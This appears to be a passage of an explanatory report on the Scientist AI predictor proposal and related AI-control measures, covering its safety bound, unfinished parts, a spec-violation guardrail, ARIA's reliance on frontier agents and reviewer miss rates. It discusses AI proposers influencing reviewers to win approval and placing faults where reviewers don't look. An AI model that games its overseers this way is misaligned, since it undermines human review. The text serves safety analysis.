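The *Scientist AI* design is meant to avoid having goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of data. The data separate facts from claims. An approval would enter the data as "the reviewer approved draft 17", and the system would treat "draft 17 is adequate" as one possible explanation and "the reviewer missed a fault" as another. This is sensible because it treats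 approvals as evidence.

Developers must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. They must choose between versions using only measurements on the fixed data. If they later observe the effects of its answers, they can add these observations to the data for a future training run, but can't use them to judge the current run. A company might still abandon a predictor because customers disliked its answers, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

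Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group predictors by how well they meet the training objective. If at most a share $R$ of the predictors in any group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most $C$, then

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\,R$$

As an illustration, if $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The case for a small $R$ is that the harms require many coordinated errors or very large ones, which few predictors would produce by chance. But a single wrong answer about the clock-hour formula could let an overdose through, and the argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

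The argument also depends on unfinished work. Bengio and colleagues state what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it. They acknowledge that a predictor might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. A predictor also doesn't draft specifications, so developers would need other software to search for them, and the argument doesn't cover that software's safety. If the software used the predictor to pick the draft that the nurse was most likely to approve, and submitted it, the incentive to influence her would return.

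The predictor may be more useful as a check on ambiguous specifications. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes blocking an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the safety specification. With "at most 10 ml an hour", this check would stop the pump from delivering 20 ml around 14:00 even if nobody had noticed that the phrase is ambiguous. But it would also block harmless actions. If someone could plausibly read the phrase as a limit on the rate at every moment, the pump couldn't deliver 2 ml in one minute, because that is a rate of 120 ml an hour.

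### ARIA's open question

ARIA's programme now relies on general frontier agents, which other organisations train. Unless those organisations cooperate, toolkit users can't apply MONA or remove rewards for approval from the training. They can still control the output format, use a separate explainer, and choose between models without looking at approval rates.

How much these agents can help therefore depends on how aligned and reliable they already are. Ammann treated this as an open question in May 2026. The programme is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as capabilities advance or the technology changes, and is considering whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

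The proposer's alignment and reliability both affect how many faulty clauses a team approves. Suppose a team wants at most one faulty clause in every 1,000 it approves. If its reviewers miss 30% of faults, the proposer can get at most about one clause in 300 wrong. If the proposer's faults tend to lie where the reviewers don't look, so that they miss 80%, the limit is about one in 800. A less aligned proposer would have to be much more reliable to be as helpful, or the team would have to spend more time checking its work.
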